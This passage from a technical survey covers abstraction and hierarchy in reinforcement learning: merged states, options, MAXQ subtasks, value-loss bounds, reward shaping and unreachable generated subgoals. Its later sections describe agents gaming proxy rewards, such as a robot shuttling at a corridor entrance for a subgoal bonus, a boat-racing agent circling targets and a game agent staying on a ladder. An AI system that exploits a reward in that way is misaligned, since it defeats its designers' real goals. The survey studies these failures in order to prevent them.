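Two walks from cell 3, one left to cell 1 and one right to cell 5, show why. A correct reward must score the left walk higher when the coin is in cell 1 and the right walk higher when it is in cell 5. A reward defined on the agent's cells gives each walk the same score wherever the coin is, so it ranks the walks wrongly in at least one case. A reward that depends on the whole sequence of cells visited also fails, because the sequence doesn't include the coin's position.

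*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves a related limit, which is that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward function based on the current state and action. A reward function expresses a task, in the paper's sense, if the values that follow from it satisfy the task's constraints. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that this limit applies to rewards defined on one given set of states. In the corridor, a reward of 1 for entering the coin's cell expresses the goal perfectly on the full set of states. The abstraction makes that reward unavailable to the planner, so it restricts which goals the agent can pursue as well as how well it can pursue them.

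Someone who can see the coin could still rewrite the reward for each episode, for example to send the agent to cell 1. In a hierarchy, a higher level could do the same by passing down "cell 1" as a subgoal. It is then harmless if the lower level has no information about coins, but harm occurs when the level that chooses the destination lacks the coin's position.

### Rewards that average over the training trips

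The fault is milder when the merged states all appeared in training but occur in different proportions in the new task. The weights in Abel and colleagues' reward average still reflect how often the agent met each state in training.

Suppose the warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for arriving at the depot with a package and 0 for arriving without one, but its abstraction omits whether it is carrying one. In training, the robot had a package on 90% of arrivals, so the planner assigns each arrival a value of 0.9. Later, orders become scarce and the robot has a package on only 10% of arrivals. An arrival is now worth 0.1 on average, but the planner still uses 0.9.

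How much reward the robot loses depends on what else it could do. Suppose it could instead restock shelves for a reward of 0.5 a trip, with no discounting. Going to the depot was the better choice in training. Under the new conditions it earns only 0.1 a trip, but the robot still drives to the depot, usually empty, as if being there were its goal.

New weights fix most of this problem, although they could not fix the one in the corridor. With the correct average, the planner chooses restocking and earns 0.5, while a robot that knew whether it had a package would earn 0.55. But the fix may be slow. If the robot averages over all its past arrivals, including 1,000 from training, it needs another 1,000 before the average falls to 0.5.

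### Habits that hide what matters

An agent can also create a misleading correlation itself by always taking the same route. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding. They contrast it with the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, who deliberately built the correlation into the training levels.

One analysis relaxes "same model", the strictest condition for merging states, to cover only the states that the agent's policy visits and the actions it takes there. It proves that an abstraction meeting the relaxed condition never needs more variables than one meeting the full condition, and sometimes needs fewer. In the extreme case, an agent that never moves needs no variables.

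In one test by Suau and colleagues, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must go to the goal of the same colour at the far end. Trained agents could take one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, so their location revealed the colour and they no longer had to remember it. The researchers then added ice that pushed the agents from one path to the other. Returns dropped because the agents could no longer pick the right goal.

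Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, describes a corridor task even more similar to the one with the coin. The agent starts near one end, collects a key there, and walks to a door at the other end, which gives a reward of 1 only if the agent has the key. Once the agent has learned the task, it never reaches the last cell without the key during training, so it can choose its actions by location alone. An agent that does this goes straight to the door if it starts in the last cell, and gets no reward because it doesn't have the key.

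Suau calculated how often an agent in the last cell has the key, for policies of different quality. The "advantage" of an action is its value minus the average value for that location.

| Chance of taking the best action | Chance of having the key in the last cell | Advantage of going for the door with the key | Advantage of going for the door without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
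| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

As the agent improves, its experience comes to contain almost no evidence that the key matters. The last two columns suggest a remedy, which is to weight each experience by the action's advantage. The rare failures then count heavily and the routine successes hardly at all. Weighting by the action's raw value instead gives going for the door a weight of 1 with the key and 0 without it, so the failures contribute nothing to the update.

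Suau tested this with PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. In three small mazes, agents trained on advantages coped with being forced off their usual paths, unlike agents trained on raw values. Most PPO implementations rescale the advantages within each batch of data, and in the key corridor this rescaling removed the benefit. Suau draws no conclusion about more complex environments.

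Learned models used for planning have the same problem. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) examines MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a model trained to predict rewards, values and the program's own actions. The model was generally inaccurate at evaluating policies that differed much from the one that gathered its training data.

### A bound for starts that training never covered

In the coin and key corridors, the rules of the environment stay the same and only the starting conditions change. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) proves an upper bound on the value loss for this case that holds even when the training and test starts do not overlap.

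Their agent need not see the full state. It receives observations, and its abstraction sorts each history of actions and observations into one of a finite number of abstract states. Training and test share their transitions, rewards and observations, and the agent uses one abstraction for both. It follows the policy that is optimal in the abstract MDP for the training starts. On the test starts, its value loss is at most

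$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{d}\bigl(\text{approximation error}_d + \text{estimation error}_d\bigr).$$

The approximation error measures the difference between the real task and the abstract MDP for the test starts. This is the error that merging histories would cause even if the agent had trained on the right task. The estimation error measures the difference between the abstract MDPs for the training and test starts. Each error is a difference in rewards plus $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}$ times a difference in transition probabilities.

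The sum over $d$ has two terms because the bound averages the errors over the states the best policy visits from the test starts and, separately, over the states the agent's own policy visits. Abel and colleagues' bounds use the error at the worst state instead. A bad merge adds nothing to this bound if neither policy visits the merged states.

In the corridor, if the coin is always in cell 1 at test, the agent's cell again determines everything, so the approximation error is zero. The whole loss comes from estimation error, because the abstract MDP from training places the reward in cell 5 and the one from test places it in cell 1. Practising longer in the training corridor would not reduce this error. The bound on the loss is loose. The agent can lose at most 0.9, but the bound is at least 1.8, because each of the two policies makes one move for which the reward differs by 1 between the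 models.

In the depot, each arrival under the new conditions adds an average of 0.18 to the approximation error, because the robot can't tell full trips from empty ones, and 0.8 to the estimation error, because the training average is out of date.

### When fewer abstract states help

Mustakim and Lehnert draw a conclusion that seems to contradict the corridor: agents with fewer abstract states should generalize better. Their argument concerns the abstract states that training never reaches. They assume that the agent's model is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ for the abstract states it has met and arbitrary for the rest. They also assume that the frequencies of visits in training and in test are random draws from a uniform prior. With $n$ abstract states and $T$ training steps, the expected share of test time in unfamiliar abstract states is then

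$$\frac{n-1}{T+n-1}.$$

After 1,000 steps, this share is about 1% for 10 abstract states and 50% for 1,000. Adding abstract states reduces the approximation error but raises the share, so the bound on the loss first falls and then rises.

Mustakim and Lehnert illustrate the curve with a version of the children's game "hot and cold". An agent searches an endless grid for a goal. It cannot see its position, and after each move it learns only whether it got closer (warm) or farther away (cold). The agent started within three steps of the goal in training and 50 steps away in the main test. The abstraction kept only the last few actions and observations. They counted how often each action was optimal for every such sequence that could occur within a fixed number of steps from the training starts, so lack of practice could not explain any errors.

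Agents that remembered only one or two steps made many mistakes because such short records don't determine the goal's direction. Remembering four steps worked best. Longer records nearly identified the exact position on the grid. When the agent was far from the goal, these records produced sequences that had never occurred in training, and the agent moved at random.

The corridor differs from the grid in $B$, the term in the U-shaped bound that caps the disagreement between the training and test models. The formula adds $B$ as a constant that does not depend on $n$. This is reasonable on the grid, where a warm step to the right means much the same thing three steps from the goal as it does fifty steps away. In the corridor, however, the two models disagree because the abstraction drops the coin's position.

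Keeping the coin's position would not have helped the agent, however, because it had never seen a coin in cell 1 and would not have known what to do there. An abstraction with too many distinctions therefore causes a capability failure, while one with too few makes the agent walk straight to the wrong cell, which looks like goal misgeneralization.

A better abstraction for the corridor would record only whether the coin is to the left or to the right. This small abstraction works for corridors of any length, but only if training includes both cases. Mustakim and Lehnert describe a similar task, in which a sign at the start points left or right towards the goal. An agent trained with both signs can solve the task from any distance using three abstract states, but an agent trained with only one sign fails on the other.

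A smaller abstraction helps when the details it drops do not affect the right action in the new task and training has covered the distinctions it keeps. It hurts when a dropped detail was constant in training but determines where the reward is in the new task. The training data cannot distinguish these cases, because the helpful and harmful abstractions fit it equally well. Mustakim and Lehnert chose their abstractions by hand and leave open how an agent could learn good ones.

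### What trained networks keep and drop

The abstractions a network learns depend on how it is trained. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two nearly identical networks on the same maze, one with PPO and the other with DQN, which learns action values. Both solved the maze. The DQN network represented mirror-image positions alike, even where the best actions were also mirror images. The PPO network grouped positions that shared the same best action. A third method, which learns values but gathers its data as PPO does, behaved like DQN, so the difference probably comes from the learning objective.

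An agent that treats mirror images alike could in principle adapt "coin on the right, go right" to a coin on the left. An agent that groups states by best action would have nothing to transfer in that case. Halvagal and colleagues tested for this effect by training agents on one of three Atari games and then on another. Earlier training usually helped DQN, but it usually had no effect on PPO or made it worse. DQN's one clear failure was the move from Space Invaders to Pong, where the axis of symmetry changes. Because there were only three runs per condition and the algorithms differ in many other ways, these results show only a correlation between how agents group states and how well they transfer.

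A single reward may also supply too little information to build a reusable abstraction. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, trained world models in a controlled task with four relevant hidden quantities. A model whose task signal was one value recovered 10% of the variance in those quantities, while a model that had to predict all four recovered 76.5%. Raising the number of independent predictions from one to four raised the number of recovered quantities from one to four. Vakalis's measure of how much a target can teach excludes anything that stays constant in the training data, as the coin's position did.

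The reward matters less when the model can learn the same information from another source. When the quantities were visible in every frame, learning to reconstruct the images was enough to preserve them. A world model trained to reconstruct images might therefore represent the coin even if a model trained only on reward would leave it out, provided the coin moved during training.

Other researchers train networks to group states by bisimulation, which treats states as similar if they earn similar rewards and lead to similar futures. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) uses it to make a planner ignore background changes. Its latent space is up to ten times smaller than that of the world model it builds on, and leaves out details the tasks don't need. Planning held up better against new backgrounds and moving distractors in a maze and in an object-pushing task.

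Toso and colleagues grouped states only by how they evolve, ignoring rewards, so that the model could serve any goal. The risk is that this criterion alone could group together two corridors that differ only in where the coin lies, because they evolve in the same way until the agent reaches the coin.

*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison, tested five methods in 370 task configurations with various kinds of irrelevant noise. Adding a bisimulation objective generally did not help a network filter out noise if the network was already learning to predict its own next latent state. All the methods struggled when training used one still picture as the background and the test used another. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in a still picture. The background never changed during training, so nothing taught the networks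 to ignore it, which is the reverse of the failure with the coin.

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) found that representations trained by bisimulation became much more sensitive to irrelevant noise when the noise was correlated over time. The part of the network that predicts transitions probably caused this.

These results suggest that training should vary whatever might matter later, including the rewards as well as the scenery. According to *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), training on diverse rewards leads an agent to encode the environment's dynamics implicitly, even if it never learns an explicit model. Random variation may not be enough if the informative cases remain rare. In grid-world experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, agents trained on randomly generated levels still learned proxy goals. Methods that picked the levels with the highest estimated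 regret were more robust, although they did not always find the policy specified by the theory.

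## Errors from planning with options and subtasks

Merging states reduces the number of situations an agent has to consider, and options reduce the number of decisions it has to make. The warehouse robot can move in four directions, grip or release, so a 40-step delivery has about $10^{31}$ possible action sequences. If the planner instead chooses among five options, such as "fetch the package" and "cross the corridor", and a delivery takes three of them, it has only 125 sequences to compare.

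To compare options, the planner needs two quantities for each option $o$ and each state $s$ where it can start. One is $R(s,o)$, the expected discounted reward that the robot collects while the option runs. The other combines where the option ends with how long it takes:

$$T_\gamma(s' \mid s,o)=\sum_{\tau}\gamma^{\tau}\,\Pr(\text{the option stops in } s' \text{ after } \tau \text{ steps}).$$

The value of choosing $o$ is then $R(s,o)$ plus the values of the possible end states, each multiplied by its $T_\gamma$. A process whose decisions vary in length is a semi-Markov decision process. *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris, 2024) uses a simpler model that discounts by the option's average duration. The difference is often small. If an option is equally likely to take 10 or 30 steps, the exact discount at $\gamma = 0.99$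 is 0.822 and the simpler one is 0.818.

Options limit what an agent can do even when its model of them is perfect. In 1998 Sutton, Precup and Singh proved that learning with a fixed set of options converges to the best behaviour those options allow. It converges to the optimal policy if the agent can also choose single actions, though the options may then slow learning. These results apply to agents that distinguish all their ground states. Most hierarchical agents also merge states, and combining merged states with options causes a new kind of error.

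### Why the entrance matters

Suppose the robot's option for leaving the corridor has had little training and steps east or west at random. A robot that has just entered the ten-cell corridor from the storeroom has a 1/11 chance of leaving at the depot end, while one that has just entered from the depot has a 10/11 chance. The abstract state is "in the corridor" in both cases. If the robot entered equally often from each side during training, the abstract MDP gives a probability of 1/2, which is 5.5 times the true value for a robot coming from the storeroom.

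The option's outcome depends on the previous room as well as the current one, so the abstract model is no longer Markov, even though the same option does satisfy the Markov property over the ground states.

Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, let the abstract model's predictions depend on the last two abstract states instead of one. This solves the problem in the corridor, which has one opening at each end, but not when two entrances connect the same pair of regions. In one of their examples, two entrances lead into a region from the same neighbour, and crossing the region takes 11 steps from one and 21 from the other. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the discount on arrival is about 0.57 from the first entrance and 0.34 from the second, so no single number describes both.

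### A room with two exits

Where an agent exits one region determines where it enters the next, so it matters how the agent chooses its exits. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) studies hierarchies in which a programmer divides a task into subtasks and the agent learns a policy for each. A subtask's reward is the ordinary reward the agent collects while the subtask runs, plus a pseudo-reward, a bonus or penalty that the programmer attaches to the states where the subtask may end.

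Dietterich distinguishes two standards for the result:

- A policy is **hierarchically optimal** if no other policy that the hierarchy permits earns more reward in the whole task.
- A policy is **recursively optimal** if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks it calls.

The two can differ in a simple maze. A robot starts in a room with two doors, its goal is in the next room, and each step gives a reward of -1. The near door is 2 steps from the robot and 10 from the goal, while the far door is 5 steps from the robot and 3 from the goal. The programmer defines a subtask, "leave the room", with a pseudo-reward of 0 at both doors.

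| Door | Score in the subtask | Score in the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Near | −2 | −12 |
| Far | −5 | −8 |

The recursively optimal policy uses the near door and scores −12. The hierarchically optimal policy scores −8 by using the far door, which the hierarchy allows the subtask's policy to head for.

MAXQ, Dietterich's method, splits the value of calling a subtask $a$ from a parent task $i$ into two parts:

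$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a).$$

$V(a,s)$ is the reward that the agent collects inside the subtask, and $C(i,s,a)$ is the reward it collects from then until the parent task is complete. For the near door these are −2 and −10. The parent task's value therefore correctly includes the ten steps still to go, but the policy inside the room maximises only $V(a,s)$. The journal version of Dietterich's paper proves that the learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy, which in this maze is the one that scores −12, so more training will not help.

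Dietterich accepts the weaker standard because it lets the agent learn each subtask without regard to its context. A robot can then reuse one policy for leaving a room across many tasks, and that policy can ignore everything outside the room.

The reward for the whole task is correct here, but the subtask's reward is misspecified. Langosco and colleagues' rough check gives different results for the two rewards. The policy scores as well as possible on the subtask's reward, which suggests misspecification, but poorly on the task's reward, which suggests misgeneralization. Misspecification is the better description because nothing has changed between training and use.

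### Fuel gauges and endless loops

The same fault can do much more harm than wasting four steps. *Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning* (Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes, 2008) describes a two-room maze in which a taxi can refuel only in the first room. The taxi starts with five units of fuel, each move uses one, and moving with an empty tank adds a penalty of 10. The recursively optimal policy leaves by the closer door without refuelling, because the penalties all fall in the second room. It scores −50, while the hierarchically optimal policy refuels first and scores 3.

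The example also shows that a state abstraction that is safe under a subtask's reward can rule out the best policy for the whole task. A recursively optimal policy never uses the fuel gauge, so someone who wants only that policy can remove the gauge from the state. But an agent without the gauge cannot learn the better policy even if it later gets the right reward, just as the agent in the coin corridor could not use a corrected reward.

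A bad stopping rule can prevent the agent from ever finishing. Dietterich adds a westward move to the original maze and lets the subtask for the right-hand room end when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room, a natural-looking rule that mirrors the one for the left-hand room. From most positions in the right-hand room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back through it. The subtask for the left-hand room then sends it right again, and the robot loops forever even though both subtasks succeed every time. Dietterich fixes the maze by counting only the goal as a success in the right-hand room, but warns that such errors can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

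### Putting a value on each exit

The direct fix is to set each door's pseudo-reward to the value of the rest of the task from that door. With −10 at the near door and −3 at the far one, the totals in the subtask are −12 and −8, the same as in the whole task, so the subtask's policy chooses the far door. Finding these values is difficult. Dietterich describes a 1995 method by Dean and Lin that guesses the values, solves all the subtasks, updates the guesses and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but the repetition may take longer than solving the original problem without a hierarchy.

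Exit values also undo some of the benefit of abstraction. In *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012) argue that an agent that ignores exit values may behave badly, but one that represents them may need a very large representation, because they depend on all later rewards. They build the exit values recursively from the value functions of higher levels, which in many cases avoids both problems. Schultink and colleagues instead have the parent task give the subtask a subsidy that depends on where the subtask ends. Their method did well in experiments, including a taxi task with 5,500 states, but they have no proof that it always finds the hierarchically optimal policy.

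The repair can go wrong if the robot keeps the option for a new task. Suppose it learned to leave the room with exit values of −10 for the near door and −3 for the far one, and then the goal moves to 3 steps from the near door and 10 from the far one. The option still heads for the far door, so the trip takes 15 steps instead of 5. The original option, which left by the nearest door, would now be optimal. The exit values were correct in training, and the robot still walks competently, but to the wrong door. This fits goal misgeneralization, and the source is an outdated preference inside a single option.

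### Guarantees for options that stay in one region

Several theorems bound the value loss of agents that combine options with state abstraction. They depend on different assumptions, and the room with two doors is a good test of what each one covers.

Abel and five colleagues restrict every option to one abstract state. The option can start anywhere in that region and stops as soon as the agent leaves it, so "carry the package to the depot" would have to be split into several options, one for each room. This restriction makes every plan over regions an ordinary policy over ground states. Unrestricted options lack this property because what the robot does in a cell can depend on which option was already running when it arrived.

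Suppose that every region has an option that is nearly as good as optimal behaviour. Running it to the region's boundary and acting optimally afterwards loses at most $\varepsilon$, from any state in the region. Then some plan has a value loss of at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof replaces optimal behaviour with these options one at a time. Each replacement adds a loss of at most $\varepsilon$, and because an option lasts at least one step, each later loss is discounted by at least one more factor of $\gamma$. The total is at most $\varepsilon(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)$. Longer options make the bound tighter because the agent makes fewer decisions and so has fewer chances to make a mistake. If crossing a region always takes at least 20 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the same argument gives a loss of at most $5.5\varepsilon$ for a robot starting at an entrance, compared with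 $100\varepsilon$ in the general formula.

Abel also proves a converse. If the best plan has a value loss of at most $\eta$, then from every state in every region some available option must be within $\eta$ of optimal. A single region with poor options therefore rules out a good guarantee. Ignoring discounting, if the only option in the two-door room is to leave by the nearest door, the value loss is at least 4, however good the options elsewhere are.

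The bound grows with the number of levels in the hierarchy. If moving up one level changes the value of any plan by at most $\kappa$, and the best plan at each level loses at most $\ell$ compared with the level below, a hierarchy of $n$ levels loses at most $n(\kappa+\ell)$. Abel thinks both assumptions are likely to hold for well-chosen abstractions, but doesn't show how to ensure them in general.

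As with merged states, a planner may fail to find the best plan available to it. Suppose the robot gets a second option, "leave by the far door", which makes a plan of only 8 steps possible. If the abstract states are just the two rooms, both options lead to "in the next room", and the model uses one average number of steps from there to the goal, $x$. The near door then takes $2+x$ steps and the far door $5+x$, so the planner chooses the near door whatever the value of $x$. Remembering the previous room doesn't help, because it is the same for both doors. The planner can find the 8-step plan only if its states record which door the robot used.

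Abel tested the theory on Four Rooms, a grid in which each room was one abstract state. With a single near-optimal option per room, all four learning algorithms found a good policy with little practice. They needed more practice as the number of options per room increased. With randomly chosen options, learning failed even after a million steps.

### Guarantees for learned subgoals

In many hierarchical agents, an upper level chooses a goal every $c$ steps and a lower level learns to reach it, without a fixed list of options. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) studies agents whose goals are points in a learned space. A network $f$ maps each observation into that space, and the usual reward for the lower level is the negative distance between $f$ of the new state and the goal.

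Nachum and colleagues define the suboptimality of such a system as the largest gap, over all states, between two values. One is the value of an ideal upper level that can trigger any $c$-step behaviour at all. The other is the value of the best upper level that has to act through the goals. They then ask how closely the goals can reproduce any given behaviour. Suppose that for every state and every $c$-step behaviour, some goal makes the lower level produce nearly the same distribution of future states, with a weighted average difference of at most $\epsilon$. The suboptimality is then at most

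$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^{c})}\,\epsilon,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, this comes to 19.8 out of 100 when the upper level chooses a goal at every step, and about 2.1 when it chooses every ten steps. The condition becomes harder to meet as $c$ grows, however, because there are far more ten-step behaviours than single actions to reproduce.

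To turn the bound into a training method, Nachum and colleagues change the lower level's reward. The new reward includes the distance to the goal and two terms that depend on how likely the new state is. Their guarantee for learned representations assumes that the lower level maximises this reward perfectly. It also requires the worst-case error over all states and behaviours to be small, but in practice they minimise the average error over the agent's stored experience. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover situations the agent hasn't met.

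The method nevertheless worked well on simulated robots. From top-down images, it learned a goal space that closely matched a four-legged "ant" robot's position in a maze. It was the only learned representation that performed nearly as well as using the true coordinates as the goal space. When the ant had to push a block through the maze, the learned space changed much more with the block's position than with the ant's. This suits the task, because the reward depends mainly on the block, but an engineer who assumed the goals were places for the ant to go would misread them.

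### Guarantees for models built around options

Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris start from a fixed set of options and look for an abstract state that keeps only what planning with those options requires. The abstract state $\phi(s)$ must predict the result of every option as well as the full state does, and it must also predict whether the option can start. They prove that simulated option sequences in the abstract model match the real ones if and only if $\phi$ meets both conditions. An abstract state that left out the warehouse door would fail the second condition if an option could start only when the door was open.

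Their abstract state has three parts: the previous summary, the option the agent took, and the new summary. This deals with the entrance problem in the two-door maze. If the robot has a separate option for each door, the abstract state records which one it took, so the model can assign 3 remaining steps to the far door and 10 to the near one.

With an approximate model, the error in the predicted value of any policy is at most

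$$\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon_R}+\gamma V_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon_T}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_T$ limit the squared errors in rewards and transitions. If the unsquared errors are both 0.01, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the greatest possible value is 10, the prediction is off by at most 1.

The theorem's comparison is always with planning over the same options in the real environment, so it guarantees accurate predictions about the options but doesn't guarantee that the options are good. If the robot's only option is to leave by the nearest door, an abstract model can predict the results perfectly, with both errors at zero, and the trip still takes 12 steps.

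In experiments with an ant robot that had eight options for moving in different directions, the learned summary kept the robot's position and body orientation and mostly discarded its joint angles. An agent planning with this model learned the task in fewer environment steps than two versions of Dreamer, a model-based agent that plans with single actions. Leaving out the joint angles is safe only as long as the options handle them correctly.

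### Abstract transitions that an option can reproduce

Cipollone and colleagues put a condition on the link between the two levels. For every transition in the abstract model, there must be an option that reproduces it from every ground state where the agent can enter the region. The option may collect at most $a$ less reward than the model predicts, and its discounted chance of reaching each neighbouring region may fall short of the prediction by at most $b$. Doing better than predicted is always acceptable. With the paper's scaling factors removed, carrying out an abstract plan then earns less than its predicted value by at most

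$$\frac{a}{1-\gamma}+\frac{b\,n}{(1-\gamma)(1-\bar\gamma)},$$

where $n$ is the number of abstract states and $\bar\gamma$ is the abstract model's own discount factor. The number of ground states doesn't appear, so the result also covers continuous environments. The bound is still demanding. With three regions, $\gamma = 0.95$, $\bar\gamma = 0.9$ and no error in the rewards, a shortfall of 0.01 allows a loss of 6 out of a possible 20.

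A model that predicted no reward anywhere would trivially satisfy this condition. To guarantee good plans, Cipollone and colleagues also require the abstract model to be optimistic, meaning it never underestimates what an option can achieve.

In the two-door maze, the discount on the last part of the trip is $0.95^3$, about 0.86, from the far door and $0.95^{10}$, about 0.60, from the near one. An optimistic model has to predict at least 0.86 for crossing the next room, which is at least 0.26 too high for a robot that came through the near door. With an error that large, the formula gives no guarantee. The designers can remove this error by splitting the next room into two regions, one behind each door, because the robot then enters each region from the first room at only one place.

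Their learning algorithm, RARL, also changes the lower level's objective. It trains each option to collect as much reward as possible inside its region, provided the option reaches the intended next region with close to the predicted discounted probability. An option for reaching the region behind the far door therefore cannot use the near door to save three steps.

RARL can correct abstract rewards that are much too high. Once it has learned an option that earns less than the model predicted, it lowers the prediction and plans again. Until then, the inflated rewards encourage the agent to try options it has not yet learned. RARL does not correct predictions that are too low, because the planner may never try those options. The proof also assumes that the abstract transitions are accurate to within the tolerance from the start, and the algorithm never changes how the abstraction groups states.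 It therefore offers no protection against a model that wrongly includes a route through a locked door.

### When a means earns its own reward

The subtask for leaving the room had a reward that was too simple. Designers often make the opposite change and add a reward for intermediate progress, which can speed up learning. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can go wrong, using an example with three states:

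- The **common state** gives a reward of 0. Trying to move on succeeds with only a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step.
- The **instrumental state** comes next and gives −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The **terminal goal** gives a large reward $M$, after which the agent returns to the common state.

The designers want the highest average reward per step. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$, an agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 per step on average. An agent that stops in the instrumental state averages −1, the worst possible result.

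If the agent's reward for the instrumental state is 5 instead of −1, its best policy is to stay there forever. Staying earns 5 per step. Moving on earns 100 at the goal, but the agent then waits about 100 steps in the common state, so it averages only about 1.03 per step. Any instrumental-state reward above $\epsilon M/(1+\epsilon)$, here about 0.99, has the same effect, so a reward worth 1% of the final reward is enough.

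Marklund and colleagues state the theorem in terms of value. The instrumental state has a high value because the goal comes next, even though its own reward is negative. They consider an agent whose reward mixes the true reward with the value. For any fixed share of value, however small, the agent gets stuck if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. With the numbers above, a share of about 2% is enough.

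Such a mixture can arise unintentionally. People comparing two short stretches of behaviour tend to prefer the one that leaves the agent in a promising position. A common method of learning rewards from these comparisons assumes instead that people judge only the rewards within each stretch. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their model of human choice and with unlimited comparisons of single steps, this method learns the value function as the reward. In the three-state example with $\epsilon = 0.01$, the agent then gets stuck whenever $M$ exceeds about 1.01.

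They trace the failure to two properties of the environment. Some high-reward states cannot be visited often, and some high-value states have a low reward but are easy to revisit. The theorem covers only the three-state example, but they point to similar behaviour in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to get a key. An agent with a reward learned from human feedback stayed on the top rung indefinitely, since finishing the level would have ended the game and cut off any further reward.

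### Subgoal rewards inside a hierarchy

The repair for the two-door room, which rewards the robot at each door with the value of what follows, is safe despite this result because the subtask ends at the door. The robot receives the value once, and the parent task then uses the true reward to decide what to do next. Similarly, if a subtask in the three-state example ended on reaching the instrumental state, the agent could collect the bonus only once per visit, and an upper level with the correct reward would send the agent on to the goal.

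Agents like those of Nachum and colleagues are in between. The usual distance-based reward favors being near the goal at every step, so it encourages the lower level to arrive and wait. If the lower level arrives after 4 of its 10 steps, it may waste the other 6. The upper level then chooses a new goal, and because it learns from the true reward, it has no incentive to keep the agent there. The delay reduces the agent's reward somewhat but doesn't by itself trap the agent.

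The danger returns if the subgoal bonus also counts at the top level. Suppose a full delivery cycle takes the warehouse robot 50 steps and earns 1, and the designers add a bonus $b$ each time it enters the corridor with a package. The robot can step back into the storeroom and enter again, which earns $b$ every two steps. This earns more per step than making deliveries if $b/2 > (1+b)/50$, which holds when $b$ is more than about 0.042. The robot would then shuttle back and forth at the corridor entrance with a package it never delivers. Marklund and colleagues cite two real cases of this kind, both of which occurred without a hierarchy. An agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles to hit the same intermediate targets repeatedly, and an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal circled the goal because it earned a reward for getting closer.

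The agents that collected surplus keys in Langosco and colleagues' maze behaved similarly, but for a different reason. Their reward was correct and gave them nothing for collecting keys, so their behavior was goal misgeneralization. The shuttling robot's reward is misspecified, because the robot does what that reward encourages even in training.

Designers can keep the benefits of a progress reward by taking it back when the agent undoes its progress. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed that adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$ does not change the optimal policy, whatever function of the state $\Phi$ is. A robot that enters the corridor gains the bonus and loses it when it steps back, so the loop earns nothing.

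A planner can score a plan by adding up its predicted rewards and the learned value of its final state. This counts future rewards once. If the planner instead adds the value of every state along the way, it treats value as reward, and a plan that waits in a high-value state can outscore one that finishes the task.

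## Subgoals that cannot be reached

The two doors in the maze were real, and a programmer had chosen them as places for a subtask to end. Many newer agents instead get their subgoals from a generator, a neural network that learns from past situations and outputs new ones to aim for. Generators sometimes output situations that could never occur, or that could occur but are out of the agent's reach. An agent that accepts such a subgoal may build its whole plan around it.

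In the 2025 conference paper *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues examine this failure in worlds small enough for a computer to work out exactly which subgoals are reachable. They call a generated subgoal a "target" and planning behaviour "delusional" when it relies on unreachable targets.

### A graph of imagined states

The main test case is an agent called Skipper, which Zhao, Alver and colleagues introduced in *Consciousness-Inspired Spatio-Temporal Abstractions for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Skipper chooses its next subgoal in five steps:

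1. The generator splits the present state into a context, such as the map, and a partial description, such as the agent's position on the map. It keeps the context and samples new partial descriptions. Each combination is a "checkpoint", a complete state that the agent might visit.
2. A pruning step groups checkpoints that seem close together and keeps one from each group. In the paper's illustration, 12 remain.
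3. The present state, the checkpoints and the goal become the points of a graph. For each ordered pair of points, learned estimators predict the reward the agent would collect on the way and the discount for the time the trip would take. Skipper deletes connections that seem too long.
4. A planner computes the best route through the graph.
5. A lower-level policy steers towards the first checkpoint on that route.

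The generator needs no information about whether or how the agent can reach a checkpoint, because the estimators are meant to supply it. Zhao and colleagues prove that a plan's predicted value is nearly right if the estimates are accurate for every pair of points. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the error in each estimated discount must be well below 0.0025. The correct discount for an unreachable target is 0, since the agent never arrives. If an estimator puts that target three steps away, the estimated discount is about 0.86, and the error is too large for the theorem to guarantee anything.

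### What an unreachable target seems to be worth

Let $D$ be the number of steps the agent takes to reach a target $g$, and let $\tau$ be the time limit after which it gives up. The agent then stops after $k = \min(D,\tau)$ steps, in some state $s_k$. In slightly simplified notation, Zhao and colleagues define the value of choosing the target as

$$U(s,g) = r + \gamma^{k}\,V(s_k),$$

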